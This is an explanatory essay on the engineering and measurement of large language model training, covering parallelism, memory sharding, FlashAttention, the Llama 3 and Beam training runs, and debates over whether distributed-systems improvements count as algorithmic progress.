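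Restarting does not help if the cause remains. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a 404-million-parameter model trained normally for most of a run of 96 billion tokens before its loss began to rise for good. An earlier checkpoint would have contained much of the same drift, so a developer who kept the same settings could train for only a limited time. A lower learning rate prevented the rise in loss. In the smaller models, so did a 32-bit last layer, though the extra precision makes one of the model's largest calculations several times slower. Because these alternatives exist, the benefit of z-loss is that it saves compute, not that it makes an otherwise impossible run possible.

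Most of the evidence thus fits the view that instability adds to the cost of training, and that this cost tends to grow with scale. The main reason for doubt is that the evidence comes almost entirely from models that developers finished and released. Companies have little reason to describe runs they abandoned, so the public record probably understates how often instability has stopped a project. DeepSeek-V4 is the closest documented case to instability setting a limit on scale. Its developers found rollbacks inadequate, but they did not test how far the run could have gone without their new techniques.

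An ordinary small experiment would miss most of the value of these remedies. In the smallest model tested in *Musec*, Muon, MuonClip and the competing methods reached about the same loss at low learning rates and differed clearly only at high ones. Comparing them at a low learning rate would therefore show a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. Raising the small model's learning rate can reveal some of what a larger run would need, using a small fraction of the compute, but only if the small model can fail in the same way. Wortsman and colleagues' transformers had no experts or router, so no learning rate could have produced the routing problem that DeepSeek met in V4.

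## How is a model too large for one chip trained?

Even a training run that never diverges needs enough memory to hold the model and enough chips to finish within a few months. A single current chip has too little memory to train a model with 70 billion parameters and is too slow to finish in that time.

### What has to fit in memory

Most developers train in mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeping the optimizer's records in 32 bits. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted what the software stores for each parameter when training with Adam, the forerunner of AdamW.

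| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The optimizer needs the 32-bit copy because small updates to a 16-bit weight would often be lost to rounding. The GB300, a current NVIDIA GPU, has just under 300 GB of memory, so the model would fill almost four of them before it processed any text.

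The activations saved for the backward pass also take up memory. For GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues report that the data in the table take up 24 GB and the activations for 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens each take up about 60 GB.

Even with unlimited memory, one chip would take too long. By Chinchilla's rule, the 70-billion-parameter model should train on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained with GB300s, gives the chip's peak speed as 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, which no real run sustains, one chip would need more than eight years to train the model.

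### Data parallelism and sharding

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch. The chips then average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. To do this efficiently, each chip can add up all the chips' gradients for its share of the parameters and send the result to the others. Each chip then receives about two numbers per parameter, however many chips take part. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 280 GB per update.

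Data parallelism saves time but no memory. On GPUs with 32 GB, it failed for models above 1.4 billion parameters. ZeRO, the method of Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes the duplication in three stages:

1. Shard the optimizer data. Each chip updates only its own share of the parameters, then sends the new weights to the others.
2. Shard the gradients as well. Each chip keeps averaged gradients only for the parameters it updates.
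3. Shard the weights as well. The chips collect a layer's weights from one another just before using them and discard them afterwards, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass.

With N parameters and 64 chips, the 70-billion-parameter model then needs the following, not counting activations:

| What the chips shard | Bytes per chip | Memory per chip | Data received per update |
|---|---|---|---|
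| Nothing | 16N | 1,120 GB | 280 GB |
| Optimizer data | 4N + 12N/64 | 293 GB | 280 GB |
| Optimizer data and gradients | 2N + 14N/64 | 155 GB | 280 GB |
| Optimizer data, gradients and weights | 16N/64 | 17.5 GB | 420 GB |

The first two stages add no communication, and the third increases it by 50%. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that with all three stages, a trillion-parameter model would need only 16 GB of memory on each of 1,024 GPUs. But they estimated that training it could still take more than a year on the GPUs of 2019.

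Adding chips stops helping when they spend longer exchanging data than computing. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second and receives 50 GB per second over the network, and a batch has 4 million tokens. With 64 chips, the arithmetic for each update takes 26 seconds. Each chip must also receive 420 GB per update, which takes 8.4 seconds but can happen during the arithmetic. With 1,024 chips, the arithmetic takes only 1.6 seconds but the communication still takes 8.4, so the chips are idle about 80% of the time. A larger batch would increase the arithmetic per update, but with diminishing returns.

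### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices within a layer. A feed-forward network computes f(XA)B, where X is the input, A and B are weight matrices, and f is a function that acts on each number separately. One chip can hold the left half of A and the top half of B, and another chip the other halves. Then

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂,

so each chip computes one term, and they communicate only to add the results. Attention is easy to divide because different chips can process different heads. Each chip stores and computes only its share of the layer, but the chips have to add up their results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

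These exchanges require very fast connections. When a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 is divided among eight chips, each chip does about 52 microseconds of arithmetic per token at 10^15 FLOP per second and receives about 9 MB. A GB300 can receive 900 GB per second over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between nearby chips, so receiving the data takes 10 microseconds. At 50 GB per second, the speed between racks in Reflection AI's cluster, it would take 180 microseconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time.

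Early experiments ran into this limit. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports training an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs at 76% of the speed that perfect scaling from one GPU would give. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used the same software to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, as Google did with its LSTM translation system. Each chip stores only its own layers and exchanges activations only with the chips that hold the adjacent layers. In the example above, that exchange is about 16 KB per token in each direction, so a slower network is enough.

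The chips would mostly be idle if a whole batch moved from one to the next, because only one could work at a time. Developers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches. With p stages, the last one has to wait for p − 1 steps before its first microbatch arrives and then works for m steps. The same happens in reverse in the backward pass, so the idle fraction is

(p − 1)/(m + p − 1).

With 16 pipeline stages, the fraction of time chips are idle is 94% for one microbatch, 48% for 16 and 19% for 64. But splitting a batch into too many microbatches makes each one too small to use a chip efficiently.

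Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, reduced the idle time by giving each chip several separate groups of layers. With 4 groups per chip, each group takes a quarter as long, so the next chip can start sooner. The idle fraction for 64 microbatches falls from 19% to 5.5%, but the chips have to communicate four times as much. A 2024 schedule by Qi and colleagues can remove the idle time completely by computing the gradients of the weights when a chip would otherwise be idle. These gradients can wait, whereas earlier stages need the gradients of the activations immediately. The schedule takes about twice as much memory.

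Narayanan and colleagues used tensor parallelism within each eight-GPU server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism across copies of the model. In a speed test with a trillion-parameter model, 3,072 GPUs reached 52% of their peak speed, enough to train the model in about three months. Poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

### Expert parallelism

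Mixtures of experts need especially large amounts of memory for the compute they use. DeepSeek-V3 has about 18 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token, and the 16-byte rule gives about 11 TB for the whole model, so its experts have to be divided among chips. Tensor parallelism would cut these already small experts into pieces too small for a GPU to process efficiently. Expert parallelism instead puts whole experts on different chips.

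The chips then have to send each token's activations to the chosen experts and return the results. If a token goes to 8 experts spread over 64 chips, an average of nearly 8 copies leave its chip at each layer with experts, and as many results come back. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), this exchange can take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3 if developers don't optimize it. Chips with popular experts also become overloaded while others wait.

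Adding pipeline parallelism limits how many chips take part in each exchange. *Piper* (2026) reports a speed test of this combination with a 1.7-trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU ran at 73% of the speed it had reached with a smaller model on 64 GPUs.

### Recomputing activations

The software can store only each layer's input and recompute the other activations when the backward pass reaches that layer. The forward pass accounts for 2 of the usual 6 operations per parameter and token, so repeating it adds about a third to the compute. For GPT-2, recomputation reduces the memory used by activations from 60 GB to about 8 GB.

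Recomputation is worth the extra computation only when memory is short. Meta didn't use it in the main stage of training Llama 3, and Reflection AI didn't use it in the corresponding stage for its own model, because their other methods left enough memory. Reflection AI did need it for reinforcement learning on long texts. Without recomputation, developers who are short of memory would have to process fewer tokens at a time or spread the activations over more chips.

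### FlashAttention

Attention on a sequence of n tokens produces n² scores per head. A standard program writes them to the GPU's main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back. The GPU spends most of this time moving data. The GPU also has a much smaller, faster memory next to its processors, but the full table of scores doesn't fit there.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided storing the table by processing it in blocks. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, which the program doesn't know until it has seen every block. Their method keeps the largest score so far and a running sum, and rescales the sum whenever a larger score appears. For example:

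1. The first block has scores 2 and 1. The largest is 2, so the sum is e^0 + e^(−1) = 1.368.
2. The second block has scores 3 and 0. The largest is now 3, so the program multiplies the old sum by e^(2 − 3) to get 0.503, then adds e^0 + e^(−3), for a total of 1.553.

Processing all four scores at once gives the same total. The program rescales the partial output in the same way, so the result is exact apart from rounding. In the backward pass, the program recomputes the scores from the queries and keys.

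The table compares one forward and backward pass of attention in a GPT-2 model, with sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of operations | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but finishes in less than a fifth of the time, so a count of operations would make it look slightly worse. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) includes both FlashAttention and ZeRO in its catalogue of algorithmic innovations.

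The memory saving matters more for long texts. With 65,536 tokens, the attention scores of a single head take 8.6 GB at two bytes per score, and 16 heads take 137 GB, more than any GPU of 2022 could store. FlashAttention's extra memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Dao and colleagues used it to train the first transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 tokens.

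### Llama 3 on 16,384 chips

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined most of these methods to train a dense model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Eight GPUs in a server split each layer through tensor parallelism, 16 such groups formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines processed different data (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). Meta also split the gradients and optimizer data across the pipelines.

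The GPUs reached 41% of their peak speed, or 400 trillion FLOP per second each. With half as many GPUs, they reached 43%. The batch stayed at 16 million tokens, so doubling the number of pipelines halved the work for each one.

These figures allow estimates of what would have happened if Meta had dropped one method and kept the same batch size. The estimates assume that each microbatch is one sequence.

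| Method removed | Remaining layout | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | One pipeline of 128 GPUs | Over 23 years of training instead of about 67 days |
| Sharding of gradients and optimizer data | Unchanged | 51 GB of model data per GPU instead of about 7 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | 1,024 pipelines of 16 GPUs | Two sequences per pipeline, so GPUs are idle 88% of the time instead of 48% |
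| Pipeline parallelism | 2,048 groups of 8 GPUs | 101 GB of weights per GPU, which do not fit |

The idle fractions do not account for Meta giving each GPU several groups of layers, which reduced the idle time. The main alternative to a pipeline was to shard the weights too, which would also have made the model fit in memory. But each GPU would have received about 300 GB per update, which takes 6 seconds at 50 GB per second. A whole update took only about 6.2 seconds, so the network would have had almost no slack.

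Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training, or one about every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of those. One failed GPU could stop the whole run, and one slow GPU could slow thousands of others. Automatic recovery still kept useful training above 90% of the elapsed time.

### Beam on 6,144 chips

Reflection AI's Beam, from November 2026, is a mixture of experts with 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them on each token. Its main training stage covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3's total compute. This stage ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s.

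The run occupied 96 racks, each connecting 72 GPUs through NVLink. Reflection AI used 64 GPUs per rack and kept the other 8 as spares. It split attention and experts only among GPUs in the same rack, where NVLink provides fast connections, and sharded the optimizer data across racks. By the 16-byte rule, Beam needs 8 TB of memory, or 125 GB per GPU if split equally among one rack's 64 active GPUs. Sharding the optimizer data reduces the amount per GPU further.

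Hardware utilization was 21% when training ran smoothly, about half of Llama 3's. The mixture of experts probably explains much of this difference. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time in Llama 3's largest model but less than half in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, which spent a larger share of its time moving tokens and launching many small operations. Small details also affected utilization. Reflection AI's program for RMSNorm occupied so many of each GPU's processors that communication could not run at the same time. Replacing the program shortened each training step by 10%.

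The run needed 103 recoveries. Training typically resumed after 9.7 minutes but took another 34 minutes to regain 90% of its normal speed. These slow periods reduced average utilization to 18%. Steps that counted towards the final model took up 77% of the elapsed time, and the rest went to failures, repeated work and 1.7 days when other projects used the cluster. Overall, the run therefore used about 14% of the hardware's theoretical capacity (18% of 77%). Reflection AI fixed several problems for the last fifth of the steps, and the share of time spent on steps that counted rose to 92%.

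### Limits from data movement and latency

Every method of dividing the work among chips gives each one a smaller piece, which requires more data movement for the same amount of arithmetic. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers. If eight chips divide the work so that each multiplies matrices half as wide, each does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices at least about 900 numbers wide to keep memory from limiting its speed, and wider ones if the data come over a network.

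Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated three-month runs of increasing size, choosing the best combination of methods for each. With H100s in servers of eight, utilization fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once runs reached about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixtures of experts. Both thresholds are at least 200 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Beyond them, adding chips still speeds up training, but each one contributes less.

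Latency, the minimum time an operation takes no matter how many chips share it, sets a stricter limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication. An update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run can make at most about 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens per batch, that is about 9 × 10^15 tokens. Chinchilla's rule matches that many tokens to a model with 4.4 × 10^14 parameters, so the largest possible three-month run is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, even with more chips.

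The ceiling grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of both the number of layers and the latency, so halving the latency quadruples the ceiling. If the largest useful batch grows as quickly with compute as one study of DeepSeek's models suggests, the limit on efficient training also rises, from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic. Wider models with fewer layers would help too, if they learned equally well. The uncertainty about batch size and model shape is far larger than the uncertainty about the hardware.

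Their hardware assumptions are now two years old, but newer chips don't necessarily raise the limit on efficient training. The limit was slightly lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because arithmetic had sped up more than communication. Racks like Reflection AI's help by connecting 72 chips at high speed instead of eight. In the simulation, connecting every H100 in the cluster at NVLink speed raised the limit for dense models to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and also cutting latency tenfold raised it to 5 × 10^31. Cost might limit training first, since 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

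The simulation also leaves out hardware failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect to be manageable. Llama 3's run had one unexpected interruption for every 2,100 chip-days. At that rate, a cluster of 300,000 chips would be interrupted every ten minutes, about as long as Beam's run typically took to resume. At Llama 3's speed per chip, such a cluster would perform only about 10^27 FLOP in three months. Developers will therefore need more reliable chips, or software that keeps most of a cluster working when one part fails, well before they reach the limits set by data movement.

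## Should distributed training systems be counted as algorithmic progress?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress leave out sharding, pipelines and the other methods that let thousands of chips train one model. Whether an estimate should include them depends on its purpose and on what the analyst has already counted as growth in compute.

### The accounting identity

The compute that goes into a model is the product of three factors:

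useful training compute = spending × peak FLOP per dollar × hardware utilization.

Effective compute is useful compute multiplied by the gain per FLOP, measured against some reference method. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on chips that rent for $2 an hour and have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At peak speed, the money would buy 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With 40% utilization, the developer gets 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of useful compute. If the training methods have a gain of 3 per FLOP, the effective compute is about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

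Sharding and parallelism directly affect only utilization, but they also influence spending, because nobody would pay for 10,000 chips if the software could keep only 1,000 busy. Epoch AI estimates that, in the largest training runs, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Utilization grew only about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with data, so Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown. The breakdown counts the added chips as hardware, although parallelism made it possible to use them.

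### The case for leaving them out

One argument against counting these methods is that they don't change what the model learns. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and marked 13 as faster ways to perform mathematically equivalent operations. These include FlashAttention, ZeRO, and tensor and pipeline parallelism. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability. By that definition, a method that leaves the FLOP count and the model unchanged is not software progress.

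Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes a different argument. He divides progress in language models into five categories:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimizers. Byrnes thinks these have probably added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, beyond the transformer itself.
- Methods that make long texts practical, which he considers important but cannot quantify.
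- "Optimizations" for a particular set-up, including parallelization, FlashAttention and low-precision arithmetic.
- Better data.
- Changes that an efficiency figure doesn't capture well, such as training models to reason at length.

Byrnes argues that optimizations cannot produce exponential progress for long, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot be stored in fewer than one bit. Developers also have to keep optimizing just to hold utilization steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. The figures in the table support this. The first five come from a reader's comment on Byrnes's post, and the last comes from Reflection AI.

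| Year | Training run or system | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | 1 | 30% |
| 2022 | PaLM | About 6,000 | 46% |
| 2024 | MegaScale | About 12,000 | 55% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | About 16,000 | 38–43% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | About 32,000 | 39% |
| 2026 | Beam | 6,144 | 21% |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because the models and chips differ. But they show no sustained rise in utilization that could explain much of the progress since 2019.

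Successive versions of FlashAttention show the same pattern on a single chip. The table gives the best speeds for attention with 16-bit numbers reported in *FlashAttention-2* (2023), *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026). The speed of version 2 on the H100 is calculated from its utilization.

| GPU | Version | Trillion FLOP per second | Utilization |
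|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2 | 230 | 73% |
| H100 | 2 | About 350 | 35% |
| H100 | 3 | 740 | 75% |
| B200 | 4 | 1,613 | 71% |

Utilization halved when developers moved version 2 to the H100, and version 3 restored it. The B200 more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but it calculates the exponentials needed for softmax no faster per clock cycle. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that matrix multiplication and exponentials now take equally long in the forward pass. A program that did one after the other would leave the matrix hardware idle half the time. Version 4 does both at once and calculates some of the exponentials on other parts of the chip. Speed rose sevenfold from the A100 to the B200 while utilization hardly changed, so under the identity, the whole increase counts as hardware progress.

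### How the same gain gets counted twice

Byrnes gives the example of a company with 60% utilization that buys more chips. The larger cluster has communication problems, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company doubles its cluster from 10,000 to 20,000 chips, its useful compute rises from the equivalent of 6,000 fully used chips to 8,000, and then to 12,000 after the engineers' work.

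| Accounting | Credit to chips | Credit to software | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software left out | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Software included | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Double counting | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

Useful compute doubled, so the first two rows are both correct. The last row is wrong because it includes both the engineers' increase in utilization from 40% to 60% and the new chips' full gain, as if utilization had never dropped. If useful compute doubled this way every year for five years, it would grow 32-fold, but double counting would give 243-fold.

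Byrnes suspects this error in Amodei's guess that compute multipliers now amount to about 4-fold a year. These multipliers include "running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware", and Amodei writes that new generations of chips have the same effect. This is consistent because he measures the multipliers in dollars, so they combine peak FLOP per dollar, utilization and gain per FLOP. They can therefore be multiplied by growth in spending, but multiplying them by growth in training compute would count better chips and higher utilization twice. Amodei's essay doesn't do this, though a reader who treats the 4 as a gain per FLOP easily could.

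Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year may be too high. He starts from a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which excludes hardware and its efficient use, and adds that progress has probably sped up since. Barnett cites growth of about 1.3-fold a year in compute per dollar. Together these make 2.2-fold, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 a year to explain. Raising hardware utilization from 40% to 73% could provide that factor once, but a second such increase would take utilization above 100%. Sustaining 4-fold a year therefore requires much faster progress in algorithms or data. Byrnes doubts that this has happened, though he acknowledges that he has never trained a language model. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate.

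### The case for counting them

Distributed training methods are ideas, and they let the same chips do far more. Training even a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which is more than one H100 holds.

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, measured how much additional GPUs help when the method stays the same. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with sharding alone and gave every GPU two sequences per batch. Going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs lowered the speed per GPU by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs processed text only about 10 times as fast. Each GPU still drew almost as much power. In a separate test on 256 GPUs, adding tensor or pipeline parallelism in the right proportions recovered some of the lost speed.

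Better methods don't always keep utilization from falling as GPUs are added. When Fernandez and colleagues kept the batch at 32 sequences and went from 16 GPUs to 256, utilization fell from 40% to below 15%, even with the best combination of methods at each size. Sixteen times as many GPUs therefore gave less than six times the speed.

Byrnes's ceiling applies to a fixed set-up, but new software's advantage over old software can keep growing as clusters grow. Suppose old software can never do more useful work than 1,000 fully used chips could, while new software reaches 50% utilization on a cluster of any size. The new software is then 5 times as fast on 10,000 chips and 50 times as fast on 100,000. Byrnes says that steady utilization can hide a lot of innovation, but he objects to counting that innovation as a separate factor on top of the growth in compute.

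Gundlach and colleagues measure progress per FLOP, but note that this omits the time and energy saved by FlashAttention, and that pipeline and tensor parallelism make large runs more feasible. They recommend measuring progress along several dimensions, including efficiency, stability, capability and deployment cost. Barnett goes further and counts all these methods as algorithmic innovations. Nine of the innovations Barnett counts are specifically for large-scale distributed training.

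### FlashAttention, ZeRO and 4-bit training

FlashAttention fits easily into the identity, but analysts have to define FLOP consistently. In the test of GPT-2's attention, it ran 5.7 times as fast as the standard program while doing 13% more arithmetic. Reflection AI excludes recomputed operations when it calculates utilization. By that definition, FlashAttention raises utilization 5.7-fold and the gain per FLOP is 1. If analysts count every operation, utilization rises about 6.4-fold and the gain per FLOP is 0.89. The product is 5.7 either way, but combining 6.4 with a gain of 1 would overstate the benefit.

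The speedup of a whole training run was smaller and depended on the comparison. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as existing programs, but their BERT run was only 15% faster than a carefully optimized record run. The longer texts that FlashAttention made practical also improved GPT-2's perplexity by 0.7. An analyst measuring loss might credit that improvement to longer context instead of FlashAttention.

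ZeRO is harder to express as a multiplier. Ordinary data parallelism cannot train models too large for one chip's memory, so for these models ZeRO was an enabling contribution relative to data parallelism, and its gain has no finite value. Tensor parallelism could already train some of these models, and where it was practical, ZeRO's gain over it was a finite efficiency gain. Neither gain appears when progress is measured by the FLOP needed to reach a given loss.

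Low-precision training does change the mathematics. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 160 billion tokens, using 4-bit numbers for much of the matrix multiplication. One version processed 37,200 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 18,800 in 16-bit format, but its final training loss was 2.1% higher than with 16-bit training. Another version, which kept the last four blocks of layers in 16-bit format, processed 27,100 tokens per second per GPU, and its loss was 0.9% higher than with 16-bit training.

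These results involve three factors of the identity. The chip's 4-bit hardware raises peak FLOP per dollar. Software determines how much of the chip's peak speed a run achieves. On the same type of chip, an existing 4-bit program reached 27,600 tokens per second and Hu's fastest reached 37,900. The higher loss lowers the gain per FLOP.

The loss penalty could cancel the whole benefit of 4-bit training. Suppose the 16-bit model has a loss of 2.4, of which 0.5 is above the irreducible level. A 2.1% increase in loss then raises the reducible part by about a tenth. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, making up the difference takes 2.6 times the compute, which exceeds the twofold speedup. With an exponent of 0.15, it takes 1.9 times, so 4-bit training is slightly more efficient. Hu also found that the versions ranked differently on practical tasks than on training loss, so neither calculation settles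 which format is better.

Low precision can also distort utilization figures. In Hu's comparison, utilization measured against the chip's 16-bit peak rose from about 44% to 86%, even though much of the speedup came from faster 4-bit hardware. Byrnes would count the savings from a new chip's low-precision format as hardware progress. That is reasonable for the effect of the new circuits, but it also attributes to hardware the contribution of the software that makes the format usable.

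### Which convention suits which question

An explanation of past capability should include distributed systems as part of the reason developers could use more chips. How much they matter as a separate factor depends on the model. Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on one set of tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests, as a plausible guess, a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizations and 8 from better data. By this guess, optimizations account for only about a seventh of the reduction on a logarithmic scale. But GPT-2 is small enough to train on a few chips, so this example is weak evidence about models that need thousands.

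The simplest way to forecast is to assume steady utilization and multiply expected training compute by the expected gain per FLOP. Adding a separate factor for distributed systems would usually count them twice. Utilization will stay steady only if engineers keep solving the problems of larger clusters, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect to become much harder above about 10^28 FLOP. But a moderate error would not matter much. Training compute is growing about 4.2-fold a year, so an unexpected halving of utilization would delay the predicted progress by about six months.

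Better systems should count as software progress in estimates of what a fixed stock of chips could yield, because they get more useful work from the same chips and there is no hardware growth to count twice. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a run at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from raising it, and matching MegaScale's 55% would give only about 1.4. Lower precision could add to this if the chips support it. Better distributed methods could also let a single run use more of the stock, which would allow a larger model without increasing the total compute available.

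## What do the standard measurements of algorithmic progress miss?

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress count the operations needed to reach some level of performance, so they leave out distributed systems by definition. Three studies with very different designs also mostly miss what residual connections, normalization and attention made possible, each for a different reason, even though these change the model itself and might be expected to show up in a count of operations.

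### Retraining image classifiers to an old target

Hernandez and Brown obtained their 44-fold figure by training AlexNet on ImageNet to a top-5 accuracy of about 79%, then finding how many passes through the training images each newer classifier needed to match it. They calculated the compute by multiplying the number of passes by the number of images and the operations per image. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, so it needed about a 44th of the compute.

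The results for some other classifiers show what this procedure rewards.

| Classifier | Passes to match AlexNet | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet | Final top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 79.0% |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.72 | 86.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 | 92.8% |

By this measure VGG-11 was worse than AlexNet, although its final accuracy was almost 8 percentage points higher. ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, has half the gain of GoogLeNet but a much higher final accuracy. Its gain is also smaller than that of the 18-layer version, which is 2.7. Residual connections made the extra layers useful, but a shallow network can reach the 79% target without the extra layers, so at this target they only add computation.

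A higher target doesn't solve the problem. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and using that lower accuracy as the target would have reduced the gain from 44 to 30. If the target were just above AlexNet's best accuracy, the gain would be undefined for a network of that size. Hernandez and Brown also tried ResNet-50's accuracy as the target and found a tenfold gain over four years, but the baseline was then the residual network. Neither measurement captures the advance from 79% to 93%, because the first system to reach a target has a gain of 1 by definition.

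The same is true of their figures for translation. The smaller transformer of 2017 matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a fifth of the way through its training, and the figure leaves out what it learned in the rest.

Hernandez and Brown suggest fitting scaling laws to estimate how much compute older systems would have needed to match newer results. This works if the older system's loss keeps falling as compute increases. If its loss levels off before reaching the newer result, the extrapolation still gives a finite compute estimate, even though no amount of compute would have been enough.

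### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used models that already existed. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text and loss on one of three standard test texts. They then fitted the equation

L = E + A × N^(−α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)),

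where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. Without the two exponentials, this is Chinchilla's scaling law, in which one term falls as the model grows and the other as the data grow. The exponentials shrink both terms by a fixed percentage each year even if N and D stay the same, and that shrinkage is what the study counts as algorithmic progress. The preferred version sets E to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

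A yearly rate of a lowers the loss as much as multiplying N by e^(a/α) each year would, and the same relationship holds for b and D, so both rates can be converted into doubling times. For example, if the effective number of parameters doubles every 24 months and the effective amount of data doubles every 12, then effective compute, which is their product, doubles every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

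In the preprint, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the final conference version, they give 6.1 months for their preferred equation and 7.5 months when they pool many versions of it, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months for the pooled estimate. At 7.5 months per halving, the compute needed would halve 14.4 times in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, falling by a factor of about 22,000.

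Nobody has observed a gain of that size. Ho and colleagues found no direct comparison in their data that showed even a 10,000-fold gain, which is unsurprising because early researchers trained no very large models. They also warn that recent innovations might do little for a model as small as those of 2014. The 22,000 figure therefore describes the fitted equation more than any pair of models.

To estimate the transformer's share, they let the equation multiply the loss of every transformer by the same constant. Across 103 transformers and 127 other models, the best fit lowered the loss by 4.6%, which they convert into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). In the conference version, the reduction is 5.4% and the gain is 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5).

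A difference of a few percent in loss converts to such a large factor because loss falls very slowly with compute in the fitted equation. The conversion implies an exponent of about 0.024. With an exponent of 0.1, the same 4.6% would convert to a factor of only 1.6.

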